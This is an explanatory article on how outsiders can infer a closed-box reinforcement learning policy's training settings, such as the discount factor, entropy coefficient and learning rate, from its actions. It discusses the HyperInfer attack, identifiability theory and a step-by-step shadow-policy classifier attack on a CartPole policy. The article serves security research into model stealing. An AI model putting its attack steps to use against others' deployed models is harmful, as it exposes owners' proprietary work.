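# Inferring the training settings of a closed-box deep reinforcement learning policy from its behaviour

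## Policies, training settings and what an outsider sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error in an environment that responds to it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define it similarly in their classic survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes the agent's current situation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action.

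Researchers have applied deep reinforcement learning policies to smart grids, traffic management and autonomous vehicles. Owners usually keep the network's weights, code and training records private, so outsiders see only the situations a policy meets and the actions it takes. In *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-Parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack, HyperInfer, to test whether those observations are enough to infer the developer's training settings. Outsiders may also be able to use these observations to infer the training algorithm, the environment or the data, or to copy the policy itself.

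### CartPole, piece by piece

CartPole is a small standard test problem, and one of those Du and colleagues tried their attack on. An upright pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right.

The *Cart Pole* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of such problems, gives the details. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The transition dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. In CartPole they are the mechanics of the cart and pole, and the agent receives the resulting states but not the equations. After each action the environment returns a new state and a reward, as Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes for all its problems. CartPole's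 reward is +1 for every step. An episode, meaning one attempt, starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

The agent's aim is the return, which adds up the rewards to come and gives later ones less weight:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. With γ = 1, a perfect CartPole episode is worth 500. With γ = 0.98, it is worth almost exactly 50, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, that distant reward counts for almost nothing, so an agent would lose little by ignoring a slow drift towards the end of the track until the end was close.

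A policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. Two CartPole policies can both keep the pole up for 500 steps and still choose different actions in many states, because one keeps the cart near the middle and the other lets it drift. Their scores are identical, but someone who watches the states and actions can tell them apart.

### Two ways to train a policy

DQN and PPO are the algorithms that matter most here. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still includes both among the major families.

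DQN (deep Q-network), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), learns action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. If the values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, and DQN trains the network to satisfy this equation. During training the agent mostly takes the action that looks best, but sometimes takes a random one, at an exploration rate the developer sets. It stores every step in a replay memory. After each new step, the algorithm draws a random batch from that memory and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Mnih and colleagues used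 batches of 32 and a memory of one million frames, and lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of 10 million training frames. They used the same settings for all seven of their Atari games.

PPO, proximal policy optimisation, skips the detour through action values, and its network puts out action probabilities directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed it. The agent runs its current policy for a while, and the algorithm then estimates the advantage A of each action taken, that is, how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others, going over the same batch several times. Without some brake this can wreck the policy in one round. PPO therefore takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability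 to its old one and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip() cuts ρ off at the two bounds and ε is the clip range. If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action half the time, there is nothing more to gain in that round from pushing its probability above 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tried several values on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run 1. The average was 0.76 at a clip range of 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. With no clipping it was −0.39. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes the clip as a cheap approximation to the explicit limit on policy change in PPO's predecessor.

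### The settings a developer chooses

The discount factor and the clip range are hyper-parameters, which are values that the developer sets and the algorithm does not learn. According to *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), experts usually set them before training starts, though some of the values change during training. A file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists all the hyper-parameters for one PPO policy trained on CartPole. The table shows these values and what each setting does. It also includes DQN's exploration rate, which PPO does not have.

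| Setting | What it does | CartPole file | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Weighs later rewards against immediate ones | 0.98 | Objective |
| Entropy coefficient (PPO) | Adds a bonus for keeping action choices random | 0 | Objective |
| Exploration rate (DQN) | Sets how often the agent acts at random in training | none | Optimisation |
| Learning rate | Scales each change to the network's weights | 0.001, then falling | Optimisation |
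| Batch size | Sets how many recorded steps go into each change | 256 | Optimisation |
| Clip range (PPO) | Removes the gain from moving probabilities further in one round | 0.2, then falling | Optimisation |
| Training steps | Sets how long the agent practises | 100,000 | Optimisation |
| Network size | Sets the number of layers and of units in each | left to the software | Architecture |

In each round of this run, eight copies of CartPole advance 32 steps each, for a total of 256 steps. The algorithm makes 20 passes over these steps before collecting new ones. The run has about 390 rounds.

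The last column matters for what follows because an objective setting changes which policy counts as best, while an optimisation setting changes only how training searches for it. With a different discount factor, for example, even a flawless training procedure may produce a different policy. Architecture limits which policies the network can represent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts architecture among the hyper-parameters, while many tuning studies treat choosing it as a separate problem.

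Two settings with the same purpose can fall on different sides of this division. DQN's exploration rate and PPO's entropy coefficient both keep an agent from settling too early on one behaviour, but only the entropy coefficient changes what the agent is trained to optimise. DQN estimates the value of acting greedily even while the agent acts at random, so the exploration rate changes the data it learns from but not the values it estimates. PPO maximises a sum that includes the entropy bonus, so a large coefficient makes a more random policy the best one.

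Real training runs stop well short of the best policy, so optimisation settings can also affect behaviour. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured the effect of such settings on performance by varying 8 settings for DQN, 11 for PPO and 7 for SAC across standard environments, with five seeds per value. (A seed is the number that starts the random generator, and two runs that differ only in seed can produce different policies.) Almost every setting had a large influence on the final return. The worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Return depends on behaviour, so a setting that changes the return also changes the behaviour. However, results for neighbouring values often overlapped across seeds, which makes them hard for an attacker to tell apart from a deployed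 policy, since that policy comes from a single run.

An attacker who has never seen the policy act still has a fair chance of guessing some of its training settings from published values. The PPO package documented in nnx-ppo's *Training parameters* has a default discount factor of 0.99 and a default clip range of 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) also started its DQN experiments with a discount factor of 0.99.

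### Levels of closed-box access

In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) call a model a black box if an outsider can get only its outputs, a white box if its architecture and parameters are known, and a grey box if it is anything in between. Closed-box access is black-box access to a policy. The outsider sees states and actions, but no weights, code or training records. Attackers with this access differ a good deal in power, mainly in how much control they have over the states.

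The weakest attacker can only observe. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) studied such an attacker in *Snooping Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one who eavesdrops on signals between the agent and the environment but cannot interact with the environment. In CartPole, a good policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so a passive observer may watch hundreds of steps without seeing what the policy does at a tilt of ten degrees.

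An attacker who can run the agent in their own environment can observe its behaviour under more conditions. In a cart-pole task, for example, they can start the pole at an awkward angle, make it longer or push the cart. Some states remain hard to reach because the policy's own actions still determine which states come next.

The most powerful attacker can submit any state, including ones that never occur in normal operation, and see which action the policy returns. In CartPole, for example, the observation range extends to 4.8 units and 24 degrees, but an episode ends at 2.4 units and 12 degrees, so the agent never had to choose an action beyond those limits in training. Its actions there depend on how the network extrapolates. With this level of access, the attacker can also use probing states, chosen because policies trained with different settings act differently in them.

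How much an outsider learns from each query also depends on whether the policy returns action probabilities or only actions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, which separates attacks that need class probabilities from those that need only the predicted label. In CartPole, an action is a single bit, while a probability is a number with many decimal places. If the policy draws its actions at random from its probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by submitting the same state repeatedly. For a probability near one half, 100 repeats give a standard error of 0.05, and 2,500 repeats give 0.01. A passive observer will almost never see the same four-number state twice. If the deployed policy always takes the most likely action, repeating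 a state reveals nothing new. Fees or daily caps may also limit queries, which is why Oliynyk and colleagues treat the number of queries as a measure of an attack's efficiency.

### Four things an attacker may want

Oliynyk and colleagues classify model stealing attacks by what they steal. Some attacks target exact properties of a model, namely its training hyper-parameters, architecture or learned weights, and succeed if they recover the true value or come very close to it. Others aim to approximate the model's behaviour and succeed if the copy acts enough like the original.

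Hyper-parameter inference, which predicts the training settings of the target policy (the deployed policy under attack), belongs with the exact properties. The survey includes earlier work of this kind on other models. For example, Oh and colleagues trained a model to predict the batch size and optimisation algorithm used to train an image classifier. However, the survey's table of query-based attacks lists reinforcement learning only under the copying of behaviour.

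Model extraction here means building a policy that imitates the target, though Oliynyk and colleagues use the term for every kind of model stealing, and Vassilev and colleagues include architecture and parameters in it. One standard for a copy is that it performs the task as well as the target. Any CartPole policy that lasts 500 steps meets this standard. Another, which the literature calls fidelity, is that the copy chooses the same action as the target in each state, mistakes included. Meeting either standard does not reveal the target's hyper-parameters, because the attacker trains the copy separately, with its own learning rate. Conversely, an attacker who knew every setting except the seed would still train a somewhat different policy.

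The remaining two attacks target what went into training. Model inversion against a classifier reconstructs a typical example of each class in the training data. For policies, the term covers attacks that recover facts about the training environment, the reward or the data, such as where the CartPole track ended. Membership inference decides whether given data were in the training set. One standard method against classifiers checks whether the model's error on a record is suspiciously low, which requires the record's correct label. Reinforcement learning has rewards instead, and researchers who worked on the problem told TechTalks that these "do not necessarily represent labels" (*Reinforcement learning models are prone to membership inference attacks*, 2022).

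An owner might keep a learning rate secret partly because finding a good one costs money. Eimer and colleagues' baseline for a set of video games was IDAAC, an algorithm its developers had tuned using 810 training runs. A competitor who could infer the settings from the finished policy could skip that search. Some cloud services also treat settings as part of what they sell. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a mode at Amazon and Microsoft in which the service searches for good hyper-parameters without disclosing them to the customer. The other reason is security. An attacker with a close stand-in for the target can study the stand-in's weights and prepare attacks that would be much harder against a closed box. Knowing the settings should help the attacker train that stand-in.

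The commercial argument is now somewhat weaker. Eimer and colleagues found that an automatic tuning tool, using 16 runs instead of 810, ranked slightly ahead of the hand-tuned baseline on average across three of the games.

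## Theory: what behaviour can and cannot determine

### Reading a discount factor from a choice

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can take a reward of 1 now or wait k steps for a reward of 2. The later reward adds 2γᵏ to its return, so an agent that maximises its return waits only if 2γᵏ is greater than 1. If it waits when k = 10, γ must be above 0.933, and if it refuses when k = 50, γ must be below 0.986. An attacker who can choose k can keep narrowing this range. For example, an agent that waits 29 steps but not 30 has a discount factor between 0.9764 and 0.9772.

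Many choices are the same under different discount factors, though. In this example, an agent with the CartPole file's discount factor of 0.98 waits up to 34 steps and an agent with the common default of 0.99 waits up to 68, so they choose differently only when the wait is 35 to 68 steps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an optimal agent typically uses one action per state, and that this action changes abruptly rather than smoothly as the discount factor varies. Because the action stays the same over a range of values, the agent's behaviour can place the discount factor in a range but cannot give its exact value.

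The attacker also has to know the reward values. Let the later reward be c instead of 2, and suppose the agent switches from waiting to refusing at k = 30. This fits both c = 2 with γ = 0.977 and c = 4 with γ = 0.955. Trying other values of k does not help, because both agents switch at the same point. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely, so γ is not identifiable from the choice alone.

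Some outside knowledge of the reward solves the problem, and for some tasks the reward is public, such as CartPole's +1 per step. The attacker may need only the ratio between rewards. If the agent collects identical items, the attacker can offer it a choice between one item now and two later, and the ratio is 2 whatever an item is worth.

### The entropy coefficient and action odds

Let α be the entropy coefficient. For an agent that counts the entropy bonus as part of its return, Cao and colleagues give the best policy as one in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The odds between two actions are then

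π(a₁|s) / π(a₂|s) = exp((Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)) / α).

Suppose a policy goes left 75% of the time and right 25%. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between the two action values, divided by α, is ln 3, or about 1.1. A gap of 1.1 with α = 1 fits this behaviour, as does a gap of 0.011 with α = 0.01. Multiplying every reward and α by ten would leave the best policy unchanged. More queries would let the attacker measure this ratio more precisely but would not help determine α.

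An attacker who knows the reward, the environment and the discount factor can calculate the action values and then solve for α. But if the deployed policy always takes its most likely action, the attacker sees only which action has the larger value and cannot observe the odds.

### What an unknown reward does to the problem

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. An attacker inferring γ or α would use the same equations but solve for a different unknown, so results from inverse reinforcement learning carry over to hyper-parameter inference.

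Cao and colleagues start from a generous assumption: the observer knows the policy's action probabilities perfectly, along with the environment, γ and α. Even so, the observer cannot determine the reward. Pick any number v(s) for each state, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and P is the probability of reaching each one. The observed policy is then optimal for this reward, and v(s) is the return to expect from state s, entropy bonus included. A count of unknowns makes this less surprising. With 100 states and 2 actions, the reward consists of 200 numbers. The policy supplies only 100 independent probabilities, because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one per state.

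Cao and colleagues treat the discount factor γ and the entropy coefficient α as known, but their formula works for every γ in [0, 1) and every α > 0. So if the reward could be anything, even a perfectly measured policy cannot rule out any of these values. In the simplest case, v(s) = 0 everywhere and the reward is α log π(a|s). This reward cancels the entropy bonus on average, so every state has a value of zero, the agent gains nothing by planning ahead, and the same policy is optimal for every γ.

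It might seem that a more realistic reward would help, for instance one that depends only on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind can explain a policy only if some v satisfies

α [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a₀)] v(s′)

for every state and action, with a₀ a fixed comparison action. Many policies fail this test. But where one passes, γ appears only multiplied by v, so a smaller discount factor with proportionally larger values fits equally well. A change in α can be offset in the same way. Neither setting becomes identifiable.

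An attacker can infer much more if the reward is known. The first formula then becomes a set of equations for γ, α and the values v(s). With 100 states and 2 actions, there are 200 equations for 102 unknowns, which will usually be enough to determine γ and α. This count is not a proof, and there are exceptions. For example, if actions had no effect on the next state, γ would not affect the policy. The count also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal and that the attacker can measure its action probabilities. Still, it suggests that settings are easier to infer on standard test problems with public rewards, and that keeping a reward function private gives a company's other settings some protection.

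*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). It also analyses how much this ambiguity matters for different uses. Two rewards that produce the same policy are interchangeable for someone who only wants to copy that policy in the same environment, but not for someone who wants the discount factor, since each reward may imply a different one.

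Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments usually determines that reward up to an added constant. The two situations must differ enough to separate immediate rewards from the value of future states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward without changing the best policy. The reward cannot be identified if adding one such term in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and also covers two experts that differ only in discount factor.

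These theorems assume the discount factors are known, so an attacker cannot use them directly to find one. Cao and colleagues also point out that the solution is stable only if the underlying equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the measured probabilities cause only small errors in the solution. Two agents with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.981 would satisfy nearly the same equations, so an observer with noisy data would learn little from the second agent.

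### Where a learning rate can leave a trace

Optimisation settings such as the learning rate do not change which policy is best. If every state has exactly one best action and training finds it in every state, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 produce identical policies, and no test of behaviour can reveal which rate was used. An attacker choosing among five equally likely learning rates would then be right 20% of the time, the same as random guessing.

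Behaviour can therefore reveal an optimisation setting only if the policy falls short of this ideal, for example because training stopped early. Suppose an agent correctly values one action at 0.5 and starts with an estimate of 0 for a second action whose true value is 1. Each update moves the estimate towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining gap equal to the learning rate. After 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate is 0.63 and the agent prefers the second action. With a learning rate of 0.005, the estimate is only 0.39 and the agent still prefers the first, so an observer could tell the two agents apart. After 1,000 updates, both estimates are above 0.99 and the agents behave the same way.

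In the same example, different settings can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that makes 200 updates at a learning rate of 0.005 also reaches an estimate of 0.63, so it makes the same choice as an agent that makes 100 updates at 0.01. Behaviour here depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates, so an attacker who does not know how long training lasted cannot recover either one.

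Approximation error can also make the final policy depend on the training settings. A network that is too small to represent the best policy cannot fit every state well, and it fits best the states that came up most often in training. DQN's exploration rate affects which states those are, so it can affect the final policy even after very long training.

A policy's behaviour in states that training rarely or never reached may reveal the most about its training settings. A CartPole policy's actions beyond the 12-degree limit are a by-product of updates made for other states and of the network's random starting weights. The learning rate, the batch size and the network's size can all influence these actions. The seed can too, which makes inference harder, because two runs with the same settings may differ there as much as two runs with different ones. Du and colleagues' HyperInfer therefore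 has to find patterns that hold across seeds, and theory doesn't guarantee that such patterns exist for a particular setting.

The remaining case is a tie between equally good actions. Training can settle on either one without losing return, so an optimisation setting could influence the choice even in an optimal policy.

### Solving for a hyper-parameter from a trained model

For some models that do not involve reinforcement learning, an attacker can simply calculate a hyper-parameter. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, studied models that learn from labelled examples by minimising

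loss + λ × regulariser.

The loss measures how badly the model fits its training data. The regulariser penalises large weights, and the hyper-parameter λ sets the balance between the two. At a minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. If b is the gradient of the loss and a is the gradient of the regulariser, both taken at the trained weights, then

b + λa = 0.

There is one such equation for each weight and only one unknown. Wang and Gong solve them together by least squares, which gives the estimate

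λ̂ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb.

For instance, suppose a model with a single weight w is trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 3. The loss is (3 − w)², the regulariser is w², and training produces w = 2. The gradient of the loss is then −2(3 − 2) = −2 and the gradient of the regulariser is 2 × 2 = 4, so −2 + 4λ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

The attacker needs the training data, the exact form of the loss and the regulariser, and the trained weights. Cloud customers often have the first two, because they upload the data and choose the algorithm. If the service hides the weights, the attacker can sometimes recover them first by solving equations based on the model's outputs. Wang and Gong prove that the estimate of λ is exact if the weights are at an exact minimum, and that for small deviations the error grows in proportion to the deviation. In their tests with λ from 0.001 to 1,000, the estimates for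 regression methods, which predict a number, were within 0.01% of the true value.

They also tested the attack on Amazon Machine Learning, a cloud service that disclosed neither the weights nor λ. The task was to fit a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, to a banking dataset with 16 features. Tuning λ and training on all the training data cost $1.02. In the attack, they tuned and trained on only 3% of the data, queried the resulting model on 200 examples to recover its weights, and calculated λ. They then trained on all the data with that λ. The whole process cost $0.16, and the final model's accuracy was within 0.92% of the $1.02 model's. Tuning and training on a 15% sample cost about the same as the attack but gave a gap of 5.1%. The comparison shows that the stolen λ was good enough to be useful, but not how close it was to the value the tuning service had chosen.

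An outsider who sees only a policy's actions cannot do the same calculation. Two hundred queries were enough to recover the few weights of a logistic regression model with 16 features, but a policy network has far more weights, and different sets of them can produce the same actions. The calculation also needs precise weights. When Wang and Gong rounded the weights to one decimal place, the error for one regression method rose by a factor of about 10¹¹ on one dataset, though for another method the factor was only 100.

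Outsiders normally see none of the training data, which a reinforcement learning agent generates as it learns. There is also no fixed loss to differentiate. PPO collects new data with a new policy in every round, and DQN's targets shift as its value estimates change. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero.

Wang and Gong acknowledge that their attack fails if the algorithm is unknown. Two algorithms with different values of λ could produce the same weights, making it impossible to tell from the model which one the developer had used. They leave learning rate and batch size to future work. Neither appears in the sum that training minimises, so the zero-gradient equation cannot be solved for them.

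The idea does apply to the entropy coefficient. The exp(Q/α) formula comes from maximising an objective with an entropy bonus, just as Wang and Gong's equation comes from minimising a loss with a regulariser. An attacker who knew the action values could solve for α by least squares, with one equation for each pair of actions in each state.

### Recovering the environment from an agent's goals

Planning produces a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the model from a policy and its goals. The model here is the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action.

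The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and accepts goals as input. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must also be competent enough that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

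An attacker can extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose they want to know how often a robot's push opens a certain door. They could give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, by pushing 100 times and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. If the two options begin with different actions, the robot's first move shows which one it is attempting. A competent robot picks the more likely option. If the push works 30% of the time, its choice flips when the attacker raises r past a value near 30. The waiting example used the same method, varying k to find a discount factor rather than a transition probability.

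Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, a perfect agent and goals of depth 100, the error is at most 0.065. With δ = 0.5, which allows the agent to do half as well as a perfect one, this bound rises only to 0.092. With a perfect agent and goals of depth 10,000, the bound falls to 0.0065, so an agent's choices reveal more about the environment when it can reliably carry out longer plans.

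By contrast, the behaviour of agents that care only about the next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such immediate goals whatever those probabilities are.

They also ran the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error was still low, and it shrank with goal depth n at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small, and the theorem does not cover agents that see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents. It also applies to less general agents, and its error shrinks faster, in proportion to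 log n/n instead of 1/√n.

A variant of the theorem may be more relevant to an attacker who wants to learn about training. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts competently according to its internal model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. An agent trained in a simulator and deployed elsewhere might therefore reveal the simulator's dynamics.

All of this requires an agent that accepts goals. A CartPole policy has one fixed task, so an attacker cannot ask it either-or questions, and the theorem does not apply to it. Other experiments have recovered floor plans from navigation policies by different means.

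As a goal-directed agent approaches optimal behaviour, its choices reveal more about the environment but less about the learning rate, because the mistakes that carried information about the learning rate disappear.

### Watching an agent learn

Many different training runs could have produced the same frozen policy. An observer who watches the agent learn sees how the policy changes, and those changes depend directly on the update rule, including the learning rate.

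Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use this to infer a learner's reward. They assume that the agent learns with REINFORCE, a simple relative of PPO. With η for the learning rate and R for the reward received after action a at step t, each update changes the network's weights by

ηγᵗR × ∇log π(a|s),

where the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The learning rate and the reward appear only as a product. Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the learning rate is known and solve for the reward. An attacker who knew the reward could in principle do the reverse.

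Suppose a policy with two actions and a single weight initially chooses each action half the time. After a reward of 1 at the first step, an update with η = 0.1 raises the probability of the rewarded action from 0.5 to 0.5125. A reward of 2 with η = 0.05 produces the same change. The change is also hard to detect, because even 10,000 observations of the policy in that state give a standard error of 0.005, and the policy would change again before that many could be collected.

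Sivakumar and colleagues deal with this by grouping trajectories from neighbouring points in training into bundles and training one copy of the policy on each bundle. Larger bundles contain more data, but the policy changes more within each one, and the paper's error bound has a term for each effect. They use the difference between successive copies to estimate the agent's weight changes, then train another network to find rewards that would explain those changes. They tested the method on simple motion-planning problems. The observer must see all the agent's states and actions during training, which outsiders rarely can unless the system keeps learning after deployment.

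Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, assume less about the learner but also find out less about it. Their attacker does not know the learning algorithm, the policy network or the environment's dynamics, but can watch the agent learn and can change physical properties of its environment, such as friction, to push it towards a policy the attacker has chosen. An encoder network condenses an observed trajectory into a short list of numbers. Two other networks use that list to predict the agent's actions and the environment's next states in a different trajectory from the same stage of training. Their predictions are accurate only if the list captures how the agent currently behaves and how the environment responds.

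The list does not include a learning rate or an algorithm, however. To infer those, the attacker would also need examples from learners with known settings. But an attacker can apparently steer a learner without first working out how it learns. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, 2022), a three-page summary of this line of work, reports that an attack strategy developed on one agent also worked on agents with different algorithms.

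## Experiments that infer hyper-parameters

### HyperInfer

Experiments are needed to determine whether a learning rate leaves a pattern in behaviour that is consistent across seeds, and HyperInfer is the main one. According to the abstract of *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, closed-box attacks are difficult because the target gives the attacker little data and the hyper-parameters have "intertwined" effects on behaviour.

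The shortage of data is worse than it appears from the number of recorded steps. Suppose two CartPole policies with different learning rates disagree in 1% of the states that a well-balanced pole passes through. A full 500-step episode then has only about five states that help tell them apart. If the attacker could find states where the two disagree 40% of the time, 13 queries would be as useful as the whole episode. HyperInfer has two methods for generating states where different policies act differently.

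Intertwined effects are a problem because the same symptom can have different causes, such as a low learning rate or a short training run. An attacker who had only varied the learning rate would attribute the symptom to it in both cases.

Du and colleagues tested HyperInfer on several kinds of policy and several environments. The abstract gives one figure, an accuracy above 90% "in scenarios such as PPO with CartPole". That wording suggests other combinations did less well. It is hard to judge how strong the result is because the abstract does not break the figure down by setting or state how many candidate values the attacker had to choose between.

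### Training an attack classifier on reference policies

The abstract calls the core of HyperInfer an inference framework that relates behaviour to settings, but does not list its parts. The usual way to learn such a relationship is to train many policies with known settings and look for patterns in what they do. Many papers call these reference policies "shadow policies". *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) used them to work out which of several candidate robot configurations a developer had trained a policy on. The attack trained separate shadow policies for each configuration, measured their performance in all the candidate environments, and trained a classifier on the results. Unlike Wang and Gong's calculation of λ, this approach needs neither the target's weights nor an equation that contains the setting, only the ability to train similar policies.

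Such an attack on a PPO policy for CartPole could work as follows. The numbers are illustrative, not from the HyperInfer study.

1. **Fix the candidate values.** The attacker considers learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, discount factors of 0.9, 0.98 and 0.99, and hidden layers of 16 or 64 units. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations.
2. **Train the reference policies.** With 20 seeds per configuration, there are 360 of them. If each trains for 100,000 steps, like the CartPole policy on Hugging Face, the total is 36 million steps.
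3. **Record their actions.** The attacker submits the same 200 states to every reference policy and notes the probability of a push to the left. Each policy becomes a row of 200 numbers, labelled with its three settings.
4. **Train the attack classifier.** One option is a separate classifier for each setting. The one for the learning rate has 120 rows for each candidate value, covering both network sizes, all three discount factors and 20 seeds.
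5. **Apply it to the target.** The attacker submits the same 200 states to the target policy and passes the resulting row to the classifiers.

Step 4 deals with the intertwined effects. The other settings vary within each group of 120 rows, so a pattern helps the classifier only if it correlates with the learning rate despite that variation. The attacker could instead train a single classifier to choose among all 18 configurations. That classifier could pick up patterns that appear only in particular combinations of settings, but it would have just 20 examples of each combination.

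The attacker also has to record the reference policies' responses in the same form as the target's. If the target returns only actions, the classifiers must learn from rows of 200 bits. An attacker who can only watch the target has no common set of 200 states on which to compare policies, and would have to summarise whole trajectories instead.

The attack assumes the attacker knows the algorithm, which *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) also infers from behaviour. It also requires training many more policies as the number of settings grows. Eimer and colleagues point out that three values for each of seven hyper-parameters already make 2,187 combinations. At 20 seeds each, an attacker would need 43,740 policies. The attacker can avoid training the full grid by drawing each reference policy's settings at random, because every policy then serves as an example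 for all seven settings.

Each policy takes longer to train on harder tasks. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that training on an Atari game for 40 million frames took one to two days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 360 reference policies would take one to two years of processor time, though an attacker could train them in parallel and reuse them against every target trained on the same game. For someone who only wants good settings, automatic tuning with a budget of 16 runs may take less processor time.

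### Judging an accuracy figure

In the example, a random guess is right one time in three each for the learning rate and the discount factor, and one time in two for the network size. An accuracy of 90% is therefore a slightly weaker result for network size than for the other two. The chance of guessing all three correctly is 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

If each of the three classifiers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for 0.9³, or 73%, of targets. But an oddly behaved policy could mislead every classifier at once, so the joint accuracy could be as high as 90%. It would be 70% if no two errors fell on the same target. It is unclear from the HyperInfer abstract whether its 90% refers to single settings or to whole configurations, and 90% on whole configurations would be a much more impressive result.

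A poor data split can also inflate accuracy. Suppose each reference policy supplies ten trajectories, nine for training the classifier and one for testing it. The classifier can then score well by matching each test trajectory to a policy in its training data and returning that policy's label. This would not work on a real target, which comes from a training run the attacker has never seen. A sound test splits the data by training run, for example using 15 seeds of each configuration to train the classifier and 5 to test it. In the CartPole example, this leaves 90 test policies, so a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

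Eimer and colleagues' tuning experiments illustrate how much results on familiar seeds can mislead. An automatic tool searched for good PPO settings on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and judged each candidate on one seed. The best settings it found had an average penalty of 71 (lower is better), but the penalty rose to 341 with ten new seeds. An attack classifier can overfit to particular runs in the same way, although these experiments did not test attacks.

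The true value must also be among the candidates. If the developer used a discount factor of 0.95, the classifier in the example would still return 0.9, 0.98 or 0.99. It might even do so with high confidence, because every example in its training data belonged to one of those three classes. A list of constant values also can't describe a setting that changes during training, such as the Hugging Face policy's learning rate, which starts at 0.001 and falls. For numerical settings, the attacker could train a model that predicts a number instead of a category. Such a model can at least return values between the ones it was trained on.

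Accuracy also depends on how far apart the candidate values are. Policies trained with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of 100, may behave very differently. Telling 0.0003 from 0.0004 is much harder, so an experimenter can get a higher accuracy simply by choosing candidates that are further apart.

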